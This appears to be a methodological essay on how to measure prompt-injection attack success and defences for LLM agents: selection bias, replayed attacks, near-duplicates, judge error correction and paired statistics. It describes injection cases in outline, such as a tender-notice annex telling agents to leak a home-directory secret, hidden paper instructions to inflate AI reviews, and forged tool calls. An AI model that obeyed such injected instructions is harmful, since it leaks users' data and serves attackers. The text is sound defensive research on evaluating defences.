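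*The Attacker Moves Second* uses separate scorers to guide its AgentDojo search and to measure attack success. A critic model guides the search by rating each attack from 1 to 10, and AgentDojo's code checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. A high critic rating alone doesn't raise the ASR.

A separate feedback scorer can steer the search in the wrong direction. Zhan and colleagues optimised their attacks on the Vicuna agent to make it begin with a fixed sentence announcing that it would use the attacker's tool, then checked whether it actually called the tool. With an agent fine-tuned to resist injections, the search often produced the sentence, but the ASR was lower than for other GCG attacks. Many of the failures were in data-theft cases, where the agent had to call one tool to obtain the data and another to send it, but the search had optimised only for the agent's first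 step.

A poor feedback scorer can make a defence look stronger than it is, because the generator uses its search budget optimising for the wrong goal. A low attack success rate after such a search is weak evidence that the defence works until a search with better feedback has also failed.

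## How the choice of attacks leaks into the results

A scorer evaluates only the attacks in the test, so how researchers choose those attacks can raise one condition's attack success rate (ASR) or lower another's even when every verdict is correct.

### Keeping only the attacks that worked

Researchers often build an attack set by trying many attacks on a target and keeping the ones that succeed. Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 attacks on the email assistant, and each has a 10% chance of working on any run. About 100 succeed and go into the set. They differ from the rest only by luck, so about 10 of them succeed when the researcher runs them again.

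Now the researcher adds a defence that does nothing and tests it on the 100 kept attacks. The ASR appears to fall from 100% to 10% because only attacks that had already succeeded were kept, so the 100% doesn't measure how the undefended assistant performs on this set. To correct this, the researcher runs the undefended assistant on the same set again. Both conditions then have an ASR of about 10%, so the defence no longer appears to help.

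Real attacks aren't all equally reliable. If attack $i$ works with probability $p_i$, the expected ASR of a large kept set on a rerun is about

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i}=\bar p+\frac{\text{Var}(p)}{\bar p}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average over all the attacks tried. This equals $\bar p$ if every attack is equally reliable, and 100% if each attack either always works or never does.

Jailbreak results fall between these extremes. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reran prompts that had worked once, 100 times each. On average, they worked 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. The text prompts worked 46.0% of the time on Claude Sonnet but only 14.9% on Gemini Pro. Because every prompt had already worked once, a useless defence would seem to cut the ASR by 54 points on Claude Sonnet and 85 on Gemini Pro.

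In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose adding a jailbreak prompt to a dataset only after it succeeds several times in a row. Suppose 900 attacks work 10% of the time and 100 work 90% of the time. If each attack is tried once and kept if it succeeds, the kept attacks have an expected ASR of 50% on a rerun. If an attack must succeed three times out of three, the expected ASR is 89%. Kept attacks have a 100% ASR during selection under either rule, so the stricter rule reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, and the attacks still need to be rerun against the undefended target.

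Monteuuis and colleagues found that requiring a prompt to succeed ten times instead of once raised the share of prompts that later passed ten more checks by 12 to 30 percentage points. The later failures disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge's verdicts, so the stricter rule was mainly screening out prompts that had got a lucky verdict.

### Attacks developed on another model

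Replaying saved attacks on new models takes little effort and tests every model on the same texts. But an attacker who works by trial and error finds the weaknesses of the model he is attacking, so replaying his attacks tends to make that model look worse and other models look better.

Dziemian and colleagues sampled 2,679 successful attacks from their competition, at most nine for each pair of model and scenario, and ran them on all 13 models. The ASRs were much higher than in the competition because every sampled attack had already worked on at least one model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ASR rose from 8.5% to 45%, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.5% to 2.5%.

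Opus 4.5 benefited because only 44 of the attacks in the pool came from successes against it. Those 44 had attack success rates (ASRs) of 44% to 81% on the other models, whereas none of the attacks that came from successes against Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus. When the 44 attacks were rerun on Opus, they succeeded at least half the time. If an equal share of the pool had come from each of the 13 models, the attacks from Opus's share alone would have contributed at least 3.8 percentage points to its ASR, which is more than its actual ASR.

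Models that join after the competition have an advantage too, because nobody developed any of the attacks on them. Gemini 3 Pro had an ASR of 16% in the replay, 29 percentage points below Gemini 2.5 Pro. The pool had nine attacks for each of 41 scenarios, and at most 13.8% of these attacks were developed on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none worked on Gemini 3 Pro, they would explain less than half of the gap. Some of the rest may still exist because attackers never had a chance to adapt to Gemini 3 Pro.

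The public subset has a stronger bias. It contains 95 attacks that worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model in the replay. Those closed models should have ASRs near zero on it whatever their real weaknesses, so comparing them with open models on these attacks would be meaningless.

The choice of source model can determine whether a target seems vulnerable. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) tested instructions hidden in scientific papers to raise their scores from AI reviewers. Attacks developed with GPT-5 raised DeepSeek's scores by 2.72 points and GPT-5's own by 2.23. Attacks developed with DeepSeek raised GPT-5's scores by only 0.15, so a tester who had only those attacks would conclude that GPT-5 was almost immune.

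A high ASR in a replay is still good evidence of a weakness. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) replayed emails from a prompt-injection contest on models that had not been part of it. Without further adaptation, the emails had an ASR of 58% against GPT-4o and 32% against Meta SecAlign, which had been trained to resist injections and had an ASR below 5% on AgentDojo.

A low ASR is harder to interpret and leaves a defence little room to show an effect. *CounterSteer* (2026), which presents a defence, replayed attacks optimised against other models, and these had an ASR of only 7.0% without the defence. The test scenario already contained two warnings against injected instructions, and removing both raised the ASR to 25.4%. Forged conversation turns and forged tool calls accounted for at least 90% of the successes on both replay targets. The defence was designed to stop this type of attack, so its good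 result on the replayed set is little evidence of how it would perform against other types.

A fairer test is to put the same effort into developing attacks against every model and defence, then run the combined pool on all of them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends counting the best attack on each example, because otherwise one defence may look better against one attack and worse against another. Reporting results by the model each attack was developed against also shows how much a target's attack success rate (ASR) depends on attacks developed against that target.

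Testers can also include models that were not used to choose the test items. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a medical safety benchmark, kept only questions that at least two of five model families had refused, then compared models from those families with three models that had not been used for filtering. This kind of filtering can change rankings. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that, on ordinary language tasks, the order of the models depended on which model had filtered the items.

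### When the attacker is also a target

A language model that writes the attacks may also be one of the targets. Da Silva, Messias and colleagues (2026), in *Método Reprodutível para Avaliar a Resiliência de Agentes LLM*, had agents summarise a public tender notice. An annex to the notice contained an instruction to find a file in the user's home directory and copy its contents into the summary. The file held a fictitious secret, and a run counted as a leak only if the secret appeared in the agent's final answer.

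Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the attacks. It saw how three Claude models responded to each version before it wrote the next. The researchers then froze ten versions and ran each one 30 times on each model.

| Target | Leaks in 300 runs | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (also the attacker) | 0 | 0% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 126 | 42.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 185 | 61.7% |

Opus may be very good at resisting injections. It may also fail, as an attacker, to generate the wording that would work on itself. Da Silva and colleagues raise this second possibility and argue that the attacks' success against Haiku and Sonnet reduces the threat to their result but doesn't eliminate it.

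The design can't separate the two explanations because it has only one attacker, so every run on Opus tests the model against its own attacks. Adding a second attacker with the same budget would help. If Opus still leaked nothing, the case for its robustness would be much stronger. If it started to leak while the ASRs of Haiku and Sonnet stayed about the same, a blind spot would be the better explanation.

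A model doesn't always have a blind spot when it attacks itself. In the study of AI reviewers, GPT-5's attacks raised its own scores about as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro's (2.23 and 2.19 points). This result isn't evidence about whether Opus has a blind spot.

The researchers accept that the gap between Haiku and Sonnet is partly built in, because Opus developed the attacks on the same three models until the results separated them. The gap also varies greatly between attack texts. Three of the ten texts gave no usable location for the file and caused no leaks on any model. One worked every time on both Haiku and Sonnet, and another worked 3% of the time on Haiku and 63% on Sonnet. The overall gap of 19.7 points is an average of gaps ranging from 0 to 60, so ten different texts could easily have produced a different result. Testing new attacks on models outside the development process would show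 whether the ranking holds.

### Thousands of attacks, a few tricks

Running ten texts 30 times each gives 300 runs of only ten distinct attacks. The researchers calculated their 99% upper limit of 2.2% for Opus as if the runs were independent, so it applies only to those ten texts, not to new ones an attacker might write.

Rewordings cause the same problem. Suppose a set has $n$ attacks in groups of $m$ rewordings, and $\rho$ measures how strongly the attacks in a group succeed or fail together, from 0 for no connection to 1 for identical outcomes. The effective sample size is then

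$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If a test uses 20 tricks with 50 rewordings of each, and results for rewordings of the same trick have a correlation of $\rho=0.3$, its 1,000 attacks estimate the attack success rate (ASR) about as precisely as 64 independent attacks would. For an ASR of 30%, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points, rather than the 1.4 it would be if all 1,000 attacks were independent.

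Near-duplicates can also bias the ASR by giving one trick too much weight. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 attacks are versions of the claim that the user's task is already finished, the other 200 use 19 different tricks, and all the tricks work equally often. A defence that recognises only the finished-task claim would stop 80% of the successful attacks, even though the other 19 tricks still work.

Removing exact copies of attacks isn't enough, because reworded versions remain. Dziemian and colleagues used hashes to remove exact copies, but when they compared the attacks by meaning, they found 63 near-identical ones that presented the situation as a simulation and had worked in 21 scenarios on nine models.

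Near-duplicates may also explain why a larger set of attacks doesn't always make better training data. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two automated attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 training cases. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set by reinforcement learning, then tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo cases with three new kinds of attack. Under the most successful of the three, the copy trained on PISmith's larger set obeyed the injection in 19 cases, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's set did so in 11.

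He and colleagues suspect that many of the extra attacks reused a few strategies in new words. Both generators get some reward for variety, but RL-Hammer's developers had reported that theirs could earn it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. To test this, He and colleagues used language models to extract the strategies in each collection and rate how well those strategies explained a set of unseen attacks. The ratings for both generators stopped improving early in the search. Nobody has checked these ratings against human labels, though, and the researchers don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause of the difference.

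The large size of an attack set was not harmful in itself. Their own generator, which is rewarded for working attacks that use new strategies, collected 8,299 attacks, and the copy trained on them failed in only 8 of the 40 cases.

Although training used thousands of attacks, the comparison between 19 and 11 rests on only 40 cases, which makes it limited evidence. If those cases were independent, the difference would be about 1.8 standard errors, which chance could produce. In the three other combinations of model and training method, the larger set did worse by one or two cases in two of them and better by one case in the third.

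The cases aren't independent either. In the published list, the 40 cases have only 17 different attacker goals, and all ten cases from the Slack environment share one goal. A model that learned to resist that goal could lower its ASR by up to 25 percentage points.

He and colleagues chose these 40 cases because simple attacks had already beaten the undefended Qwen3-4B on them. This saves effort because their automated searches can take about 250 tries per case, and the undefended agent is already known to be able to read and carry out each injection. But it again selects for attack success. They describe the results as a stress test, not an estimate for the 420 cases in their wider AgentDojo sample, where the ASR would probably be lower.

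The selection doesn't obviously favour either trained copy, because both faced the same 40 cases. It would matter if someone compared the 19 failures with the 40 out of 40 failures that got the cases into the set, since part of that drop could be luck. The selection also complicates comparisons with other models. A genetic search, which repeatedly modifies its earlier attacks, succeeded on 17.5% of the cases against an undefended Llama 3.1 8B and on 92.5% against GPT-OSS-20B. Those models may have different weak points from Qwen's, which a set chosen for Qwen would miss.

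A harness can reduce the effect of near-duplicates by grouping attacks by technique and weighting each technique equally. When it estimates uncertainty, it should resample whole groups instead of single attacks. Testing a random sample of cases alongside the hard ones would show how far the stress-test results apply elsewhere.

### The mix of attacks in a benchmark

Even a set without duplicates can leave out whole kinds of attack. Chang and colleagues classify injections by nine properties with two categories each. For example, an injection may be visible or hidden, come in one piece or several, and act at once or wait for a condition. In the nine benchmarks they classified, most attacks were visible, readable as written, in one piece and unconditional, and didn't try to change the agent's memory or settings.

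A benchmark can be large and still have narrow coverage. The LLMail-Inject dataset has 208,095 different attacks but only four attack scenarios. Across all nine benchmarks, 19 of the 144 possible pairs of categories never occurred together. The gaps were concentrated in the rarer categories, where 15 of 36 pairs were missing.

An overall ASR is an average over the kinds of attack in the benchmark, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose the undefended assistant obeys 40% of each kind of injection. Defence X stops all unconditional injections but no conditional ones, and defence Y stops half of each.

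| | Unconditional attacks | Conditional attacks | ASR if 10% are conditional | ASR if 70% are conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence X | 0% | 40% | 4% | 28% |
| Defence Y | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

X looks five times as good as Y on the first benchmark but worse on the second. Within each benchmark, both defences face the same attacks and the same scoring rule, so only the difference in the mix of attacks between the benchmarks explains the reversal.

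Some real defences could behave like X. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time without the user's real request and looks for matching tool calls. An injection that acts only if the user asks to pay an invoice may stay inactive in that second run, and MELON would then find no match.

Changing the mix of attacks can change how defences compare. Chang and colleagues rewrote 40 AgentDojo cases to make the attacks conditional, related to the user's topic, and aimed at changing the content of an action instead of the choice of tool. None of the original attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna, with or without each of four defences, so the test couldn't distinguish between the defences. The rewritten attacks succeeded in 7 cases without a defence, 8 with MELON, 3 with each of two defences that screen the input, and 1 with CaMeL, which separates planning from the handling of untrusted data.

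The researchers chose GPT-5.6-Luna partly because it resisted all 40 originals. Choosing a model this way can bias the ASR on the originals downward, but it is unlikely to explain the contrast with the variants. If the true ASR on the originals had been 17.5%, as measured on the variants, the probability of all 40 failing would have been about 1 in 2,200. The experiment doesn't show which of the three properties mattered, because every variant had all three. The difference between 7 and 8 successes is also not evidence that MELON made things worse.

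Reporting the ASR for each kind of attack would let readers apply their own weights. An email provider that expects many conditional attacks could then choose Y over X, regardless of the benchmark's average. Chang and colleagues also want benchmark developers to state which categories and combinations they leave out. The mix of attacks also affects utility, because some injections overwrite information that the user's task needs.

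### Templates the defence has already seen

A defence trained on examples may learn the wording of particular attacks rather than how to recognise injections. If the same templates appear in the test, the defence looks better than it is. Suppose a detector catches 98% of attacks that use templates in its training data and 50% of the rest. If 60% of the test attacks use those templates, the detector catches about 79% of the test set, but it would still miss half the attacks from someone using new wording.

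Splitting the examples at random doesn't prevent leakage, because one rewording of an attack can end up in the training data and another in the test data. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, puts every paraphrase and disguised version of an attack in the same split as the original. Its developers also freeze the splits and publish their hashes.

Both the templates and the documents in a test can be new to the detector. *The Model's Tell* (2026), which studies attacks that leak private context, has separate test sets for new documents with known templates, known documents with new templates, and new documents with new templates. If a detector does well on the first set and badly on the second, it has probably learned the templates.

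Detectors can also learn to recognise the dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) combines 17 groups of data for testing classifiers of malicious prompts, of which six contain only malicious examples and five only harmless ones. A classifier that learned the style of one of these eleven groups could label every example in it correctly without recognising an attack. Training on all the groups but one, testing on the group left out, and repeating this for each group fixes the problem. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites research in which ordinary train-test splits inflated detectors' scores by several points compared with this method.

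He et al. took similar precautions. They trained their agents on one benchmark, AgentDyn, and tested them on others, leaving out the simple attack templates they had used early in training. The separation isn't complete, because AgentDyn extends AgentDojo, one of the test benchmarks. The two share email and banking tools and have some similar attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Good results on AgentDojo are therefore weaker evidence that the agents resist attacks with unfamiliar goals than good results on an unrelated benchmark would be.

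### Names and markers in the attack text

Blinding the scorer removes the labels from each run, but details in the attacks can still reveal the condition. Suppose one attack set asks the email assistant to forward files to an address containing the word "attacker", and another uses an ordinary-looking company address. A judge may be more likely to report a compromise in runs with the first address.

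Suppose both sets have a true success rate of 20% and the judge correctly flags 90% of the successes in each. If it also wrongly flags 8% of failures as successes in the first set and 2% in the second, the expected ASRs are 24.4% and 19.6%. The address alone then accounts for the gap of almost five points. The target assistant may also refuse to write to a suspicious-looking address, which would make the first set seem weaker. Drawing the names and addresses for both sets at random from the same list removes both biases.

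Even an exact check for a marker can give a wrong result if the agent merely quotes an attack that contains the marker. To rule this out, the harness by da Silva and colleagues checks that the secret doesn't appear in any attack text.

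## How to check a harness

Suppose the developers of the email assistant add a defence that marks text from outside senders as untrusted. They have 40 attacks with five wordings each, or 200 test cases, and they run every case once without the defence and once with it. The judge's verdicts on these 400 runs give an attack success rate (ASR) of 35.5% without the defence and 20.0% with it. The audit below, with invented numbers, checks how much of that 15.5-point drop comes from the defence.

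### Fixing the rule before the runs

Before anyone sees a result, the developers write down these decisions:

| Decision | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The defence lowers the true success rate on these 200 cases |
| Smallest drop worth having | 5 points |
| Criterion | The assistant carries out the attacker's instruction, or tries to and gets a detail wrong |
| Final scorer and cutoff | A judge that rates each run from 0 to 10, with 7 or more counting as success |
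| Attempt budget | One run per case in each condition |
| Invalid runs | Rerun once, then count as a failed attack |
| Human labels | 70 runs per condition, or all 400 if the corrected interval is wider than 20 points |
| Analysis | Difference within pairs, with the five wordings of an attack kept together |

The cutoff for counting an attack as successful belongs in the plan because changing it can change the result even when the runs and the judge's ratings stay the same. When Wan and colleagues applied a cutoff of 3 to a judge's ratings on a five-point scale, the attack success rate (ASR) of a jailbreak was 4.6%. Counting only the top rating as a success lowered it to 1.3%.

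If developers can choose between two cutoffs, two scorers and two treatments of invalid runs after seeing the data, they can analyse it in eight ways and report the best result. If the eight results were independent, a useless defence would have a 34% chance of producing at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level. The real chance is lower because the analyses share runs, but it is still above 5%.

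In this test, three runs crashed again when rerun, one without the defence and two with it. They count as failed attacks. Counting only the two defended runs as successful attacks would shrink the drop from 15.5 to 14.5 points, so the crashes hardly affect the result.

The rule for extra labels depends on the width of the interval, not on whether the result favours the defence. Otherwise the developers could stop labelling as soon as they liked the result.

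### Three control runs

The developers then run three controls in both conditions. The first has no injection. The second replaces the attack with text of the same length, in the same place, that contains the same names and addresses but no instruction. The third uses an attack that has worked reliably on the undefended assistant.

| Control | Judged successes, no defence | Judged successes, defence | User tasks completed, no defence | User tasks completed, defence |
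|---|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 184 | 182 |
| Inert text | 3 of 200 | 2 of 200 | 183 | 164 |
| Known attack | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 | not scored | not scored |

If attacks were scored as successful in runs without an injection, it would mean that the judge was wrong or that the assistant takes the attacker's action anyway as part of the user's task. Zero successes is reassuring only if there are enough runs. With 0 of 200, the upper end of a 95% interval is 1.9%. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports 0 of 20 in the same kind of control, which puts the upper end at 16.1%.

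The inert text can expose errors that the first control, a run without an injection, misses. An early version of Rashidi's scorer counted a success whenever the agent called any action tool and the attacker's address or other target string appeared anywhere in the record. This bug added five false successes. An inert text containing the target string could reveal the bug, but the first control couldn't, because the string normally enters the record with the attack text.

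In the invented test, the judge flagged only a few inert texts, but the defended assistant completed 19 fewer user tasks than the undefended one. Without added text, the defended assistant completed almost as many tasks as the undefended one. The defence therefore seems to make the assistant ignore some harmless material, a drawback that the ASR doesn't measure.

If the known attack fails in both conditions, the text might not be reaching the assistant, or the scorer might be unable to recognise a success. Rashidi found a bug that kept the attack text from reaching the agent in five combinations of scenario and position, which made those failures look like resistance. If the known attack fails only with the defence, the developers should check the transcripts, because the defence may have worked or may have broken the tool that delivers the text. Here the known attack still succeeded 12 times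 with the defence, so both the delivery and the scorer work in that condition.

### Rescoring the stored runs

Next, the developers rescore all 400 transcripts with the final scorer to confirm that it reproduces its results. They also score the transcripts with a judge from another model family, using the same instructions, and with a program that counts only completed actions.

| Scorer | No defence | Defence | Drop |
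|---|---|---|---|
| Final scorer | 71 (35.5%) | 40 (20.0%) | 15.5 points |
| Second judge | 66 (33.0%) | 43 (21.5%) | 11.5 points |
| Program | 44 (22.0%) | 31 (15.5%) | 6.5 points |

The defence helps according to all three scorers, but by different amounts. Some of the gap between the judges and the program is legitimate, because the program ignores failed attempts. The two judges apply the same criterion, so the four-point difference between them comes from scoring errors by at least one judge. If the direction of the effect had reversed between scorers, the developers could claim only that the defence helps according to one scorer.

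*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) measured how much scoring errors can distort a difference between two conditions. It used language models' answers about invented films, cities and scientists, a different task from prompt injection but one that involves the same kind of comparison. The automatic scorer did well in a check of 288 responses, with an F1 score of 0.916. Crayton then compared two follow-up prompts on 300 matched combinations of model and question. One expressed confidence in the model's knowledge, and the other neutrally asked it to reconsider.

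The automatic scorer flagged unsupported claims 9.3 points more often with the confident prompt. When an LLM rater labelled the same answers, the difference was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The scorer's difference was 7.0 points larger than the rater's (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). A second LLM rater's labels also gave a difference of 2.3 points. Nobody labelled the answers by hand, so the agreement between the two raters is the only evidence that they were right.

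### Labels from people who don't know the condition

To find out which scorer is right, the developers draw 70 runs at random from each condition and mix them. Two people label every run using the written criterion. They see the user task, the attacker's goal and the assistant's actions, but not the condition, the judge's verdict or the marks that the defence adds to the text. They disagree on 6 of the 140 runs, and a third person decides those.

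| | No defence | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 20 | 10 |
| Of these, marked as successes by the judge | 19 | 8 |
| Real failures | 50 | 60 |
| Of these, marked as successes by the judge | 5 | 3 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The judge was right on 129 of the 140 runs (92%), but its errors raise the undefended attack success rate more than the defended one. The labels also leave its error rates very uncertain. In the defended runs, the judge found 8 of the 10 successful attacks, so the 95% interval for its true positive rate there is 49% to 94%.

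The sample has to be random, because error rates from difficult runs don't apply to the whole test. For Crayton's neutral prompt, 66.7% of the scorer's flags were correct in a sample weighted towards difficult cases, compared with 95.8% in a balanced sample. Labelling difficult runs is still a good way to discover what kinds of mistakes a scorer makes.

### Correcting the attack success rates

With these error rates, the developers can turn the formula for the expected ASR around and solve it for the true success rate:

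$$\hat a=\frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

The numerator subtracts the ASR that false positives would produce if every attack failed. The denominator rescales the result, because the expected ASR rises only from the FPR to the TPR as the real success rate goes from 0% to 100%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes this correction from Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on screening tests.

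The estimate is $(0.355-0.10)/(0.95-0.10)=0.30$ for the undefended assistant and $(0.20-0.05)/(0.80-0.05)=0.20$ for the defended one, so the estimated drop is 10 points instead of 15.5. Using the error rates from the undefended condition for both would have given 11.8% for the defended assistant and a drop of 18.2 points, a larger error than leaving the rates uncorrected.

The estimates are less certain than the original ASRs, because the developers measured the error rates on small samples. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance that includes this:

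$$\text{Var}(\hat a)\approx\frac{\dfrac{\text{ASR}(1-\text{ASR})}{n}+(1-\hat a)^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0}+\hat a^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs in the condition, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of labelled failures and successes. The standard errors are 5.6 points without the defence and 5.9 with it. If the two estimates were independent, the 95% interval for the drop would run from −6 to 26 points. Treating the error rates as exact would have given −1 to 21. (Both intervals are approximate, because the conditions share test cases and the labelled runs are also part of the test.)

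The correction fails when the TPR is close to the FPR because it divides by the difference between them. For a judge with a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, it divides by 0.10, which multiplies every chance error in the ASR by ten. With 200 runs and an ASR near 50%, the standard error grows from 3.5 percentage points to 35, before adding the uncertainty in the TPR and FPR. If the TPR and FPR are equal, the correction divides by zero.

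Weak judges also need more labels. For a judge that is right with the same probability $q$ on successes and failures, Lee and colleagues show that the correction reduces bias once there are more than about $2q/(2q-1)^2$ labels, split equally between successes and failures. That is about 3 labels for a judge that is right 90% of the time, 30 at 60% and 110 at 55%, though a narrow interval requires many more.

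An ASR of zero is also hard to correct, because with the defended error rates the formula would return −6.7%, which can't be a success rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for transaction agents, describes a batch in which the judge reported no agent failures, and argues that the true rate then can't be bounded without human labels. Labels from an earlier batch help only if the judge still makes the same errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of labels for several models requires the same assumption.

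Crayton tried the correction on another pair of prompts. With 48 labelled responses per prompt, it reduced the difference from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Labelling all the matched answers directly gave 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. Direct labels are the better choice when there are few enough runs to label them all, and here there are only 400. The corrected interval is also wider than the 20 points the plan allows, so the two people label the remaining 260 runs.

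### Comparing the pairs

The full labels show 61 real successes without the defence and 39 with it, a drop of 11 points. Since each case ran in both conditions, the developers can sort the pairs by outcome:

| | Success with the defence | Failure with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Success without the defence | 24 | 37 |
| Failure without the defence | 15 | 124 |

The 148 pairs with the same outcome in both conditions don't help to decide which condition has more successes. McNemar's test uses only the other 52. If the defence made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to fall on either side. With $b$ pairs in which only the undefended run succeeded and $c$ in which only the defended run did, the test statistic is

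$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(37-15)^2}{52}=9.3$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.002. The p-value doesn't measure how much the defence helps, so the developers also calculate a standard error for the difference:

$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With $n=200$ pairs, it is 3.5 points, and the 95% interval for the drop is 4.1 to 17.9 points.

Both calculations assume that the 200 pairs are independent, but the pairs include five wordings of each of 40 attacks. The developers therefore average the difference over the five wordings and treat each attack as one observation. The 40 averages have a mean of 11 points and a standard deviation of 30. The standard error is $30/\sqrt{40}=4.7$ points, the interval widens to between 1.4 and 20.6 points, and the p-value is about 0.03.

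The defence probably lowers the success rate of attacks like these, but the developers can't tell from the data whether the drop is at least 5 points, the minimum they had set as worthwhile. They also know from the inert text that the defence makes some user tasks fail. They would need new attacks to narrow the interval.

The judge's verdicts would have made the result look much clearer. If 43 pairs changed from success to failure and 12 changed from failure to success, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.00003, even though the verdicts overstated the drop.

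A final check, which Crayton also used, is to count how many labels would have to change to erase the difference. Here, 22 of 400 would have to change, all favouring the same condition. The two people disagreed on about 4% of the first 140 runs. At that rate they would disagree on 17 of 400, and those disagreements are unlikely to all go one way. In Crayton's study, changing 7 of 600 labels would have erased the 2.3-point difference.

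If a test has too many runs to label, the developers could combine the correction with the grouping of attacks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares human and AI reviews of scientific papers, gives a worked example. It draws 10,000 new samples of whole papers, draws new error rates for the classifier each time, and applies the correction to each sample. An injection test would sample whole attacks instead of papers.

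### Checking which test a study used

A reader can apply part of this audit to published results. Rashidi's May 2026 study tested GPT-4o-mini on 20 scenarios, varying the framing of an injected instruction. The instruction succeeded in 5 scenarios when it was neutral, 11 when it sounded helpful, 12 when it claimed authority and 15 when it gave the agent a new persona. The abstract describes the range from 25% to 75% as not statistically significant with 20 runs per condition.

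The study did not test that range. It used Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions from separate samples, to compare each of the other framings with the authority framing. The p-values were 0.054 for neutral, 1.000 for helpful and 0.501 for persona. The same test on neutral against persona (5 of 20 against 15 of 20) gives a p-value of about 0.004.

Fisher's test isn't ideal either, because all the framings used the same 20 scenarios. McNemar's test suits paired results like these, but it requires each scenario's outcome under both framings, and the paper gives results only by category. In the file category, for instance, attacks succeeded in all four scenarios with persona and in one with neutral, so that one must have succeeded under both. The category counts imply at least two such scenarios in total. The exact McNemar p-value for persona against neutral would therefore be between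 0.002 and 0.021, depending on how many scenarios succeeded under both framings. For neutral against authority, the paper reports 0.054, but the paired p-value could fall on either side of 0.05, anywhere from 0.016 to 0.14.

However, the gap between the neutral and persona framings is the largest of six possible gaps, and anyone who picks it after seeing the results should allow for the other five. Multiplying the paired p-values by six gives 0.012 to 0.13. A single chi-squared test of all four framings avoids having to pick a pair and gives about 0.014, although it ignores the pairing. The results are decent evidence that the four texts differ in effectiveness, but weaker evidence about framing in general, because the neutral, helpful and persona framings each used a single template.

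The study's main result, on injection depth, also needs checking. Depth is the position of the poisoned tool output in the agent's sequence of tool calls. The attack success rate was 60% at the first position, 20% at the second, 10% at the third, and zero at the fourth and fifth. Rashidi tested the drop from the first position to the second with Fisher's test and reported a p-value of 0.023. The paper lists the outcome of each scenario at each depth, so a reader can do the paired test. Ten scenarios succeeded only at the first position and two only at the second, which gives an exact p-value of 0.039.

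The drop is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but most of it comes from runs that ended before the agent reached the attack text, not from resistance. At the second position, this happened in 13 of 20 runs. Rashidi used the number of tool calls to identify the runs in which the agent did reach the text. In those runs, the attack succeeded in 12 of 18 at the first position, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. No scenario needed more than three tools, so the agent rarely got as far as the fourth or fifth position.

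### What another team needs to repeat the scoring

Another team can repeat the scoring without running the assistant again if it has the following:

- **The plan**, with its date and any later changes.
- **The test cases:** the user task, attacker goal, attack text and point of insertion for each, with hashes and a note of which texts are wordings of the same attack.
- **The target:** the exact model version, system prompt, tools, settings and defence.
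- **The runs:** the full transcript, final state, errors and time of each run, with an identifier that links the two runs in a pair. The controls, crashes and reruns belong here too.
- **The scoring rule:** the criterion, the code or judge prompt, the judge's model version and settings, the cutoff, the treatment of invalid runs and the method of aggregation.
- **The verdicts:** every scorer's verdict on every run, including the rating before the cutoff.
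- **The human labels:** the instructions, the method of sampling, what the labellers could see, and each person's label before anyone settled the disagreements.

Crayton's public release contains most of the equivalent material: responses, prompts, automatic labels, both raters' labels, analysis code and hashes. Publishing everything is harder when the attacks still work on current systems. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* withholds its attack prompts and the evaluator's prompts and cutoffs. Its developers keep them, along with the responses and scoring records, for authorised auditors, so readers have to rely on those auditors.

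Before publishing, the developers can test their record by giving it to a colleague who took no part in the work. The colleague tries to reproduce the two original counts, 71 and 40, from the stored ratings and the written rule, then runs the judge again on 20 of the transcripts. If the colleague's counts don't match the original ones, part of the scoring rule is missing from the record.
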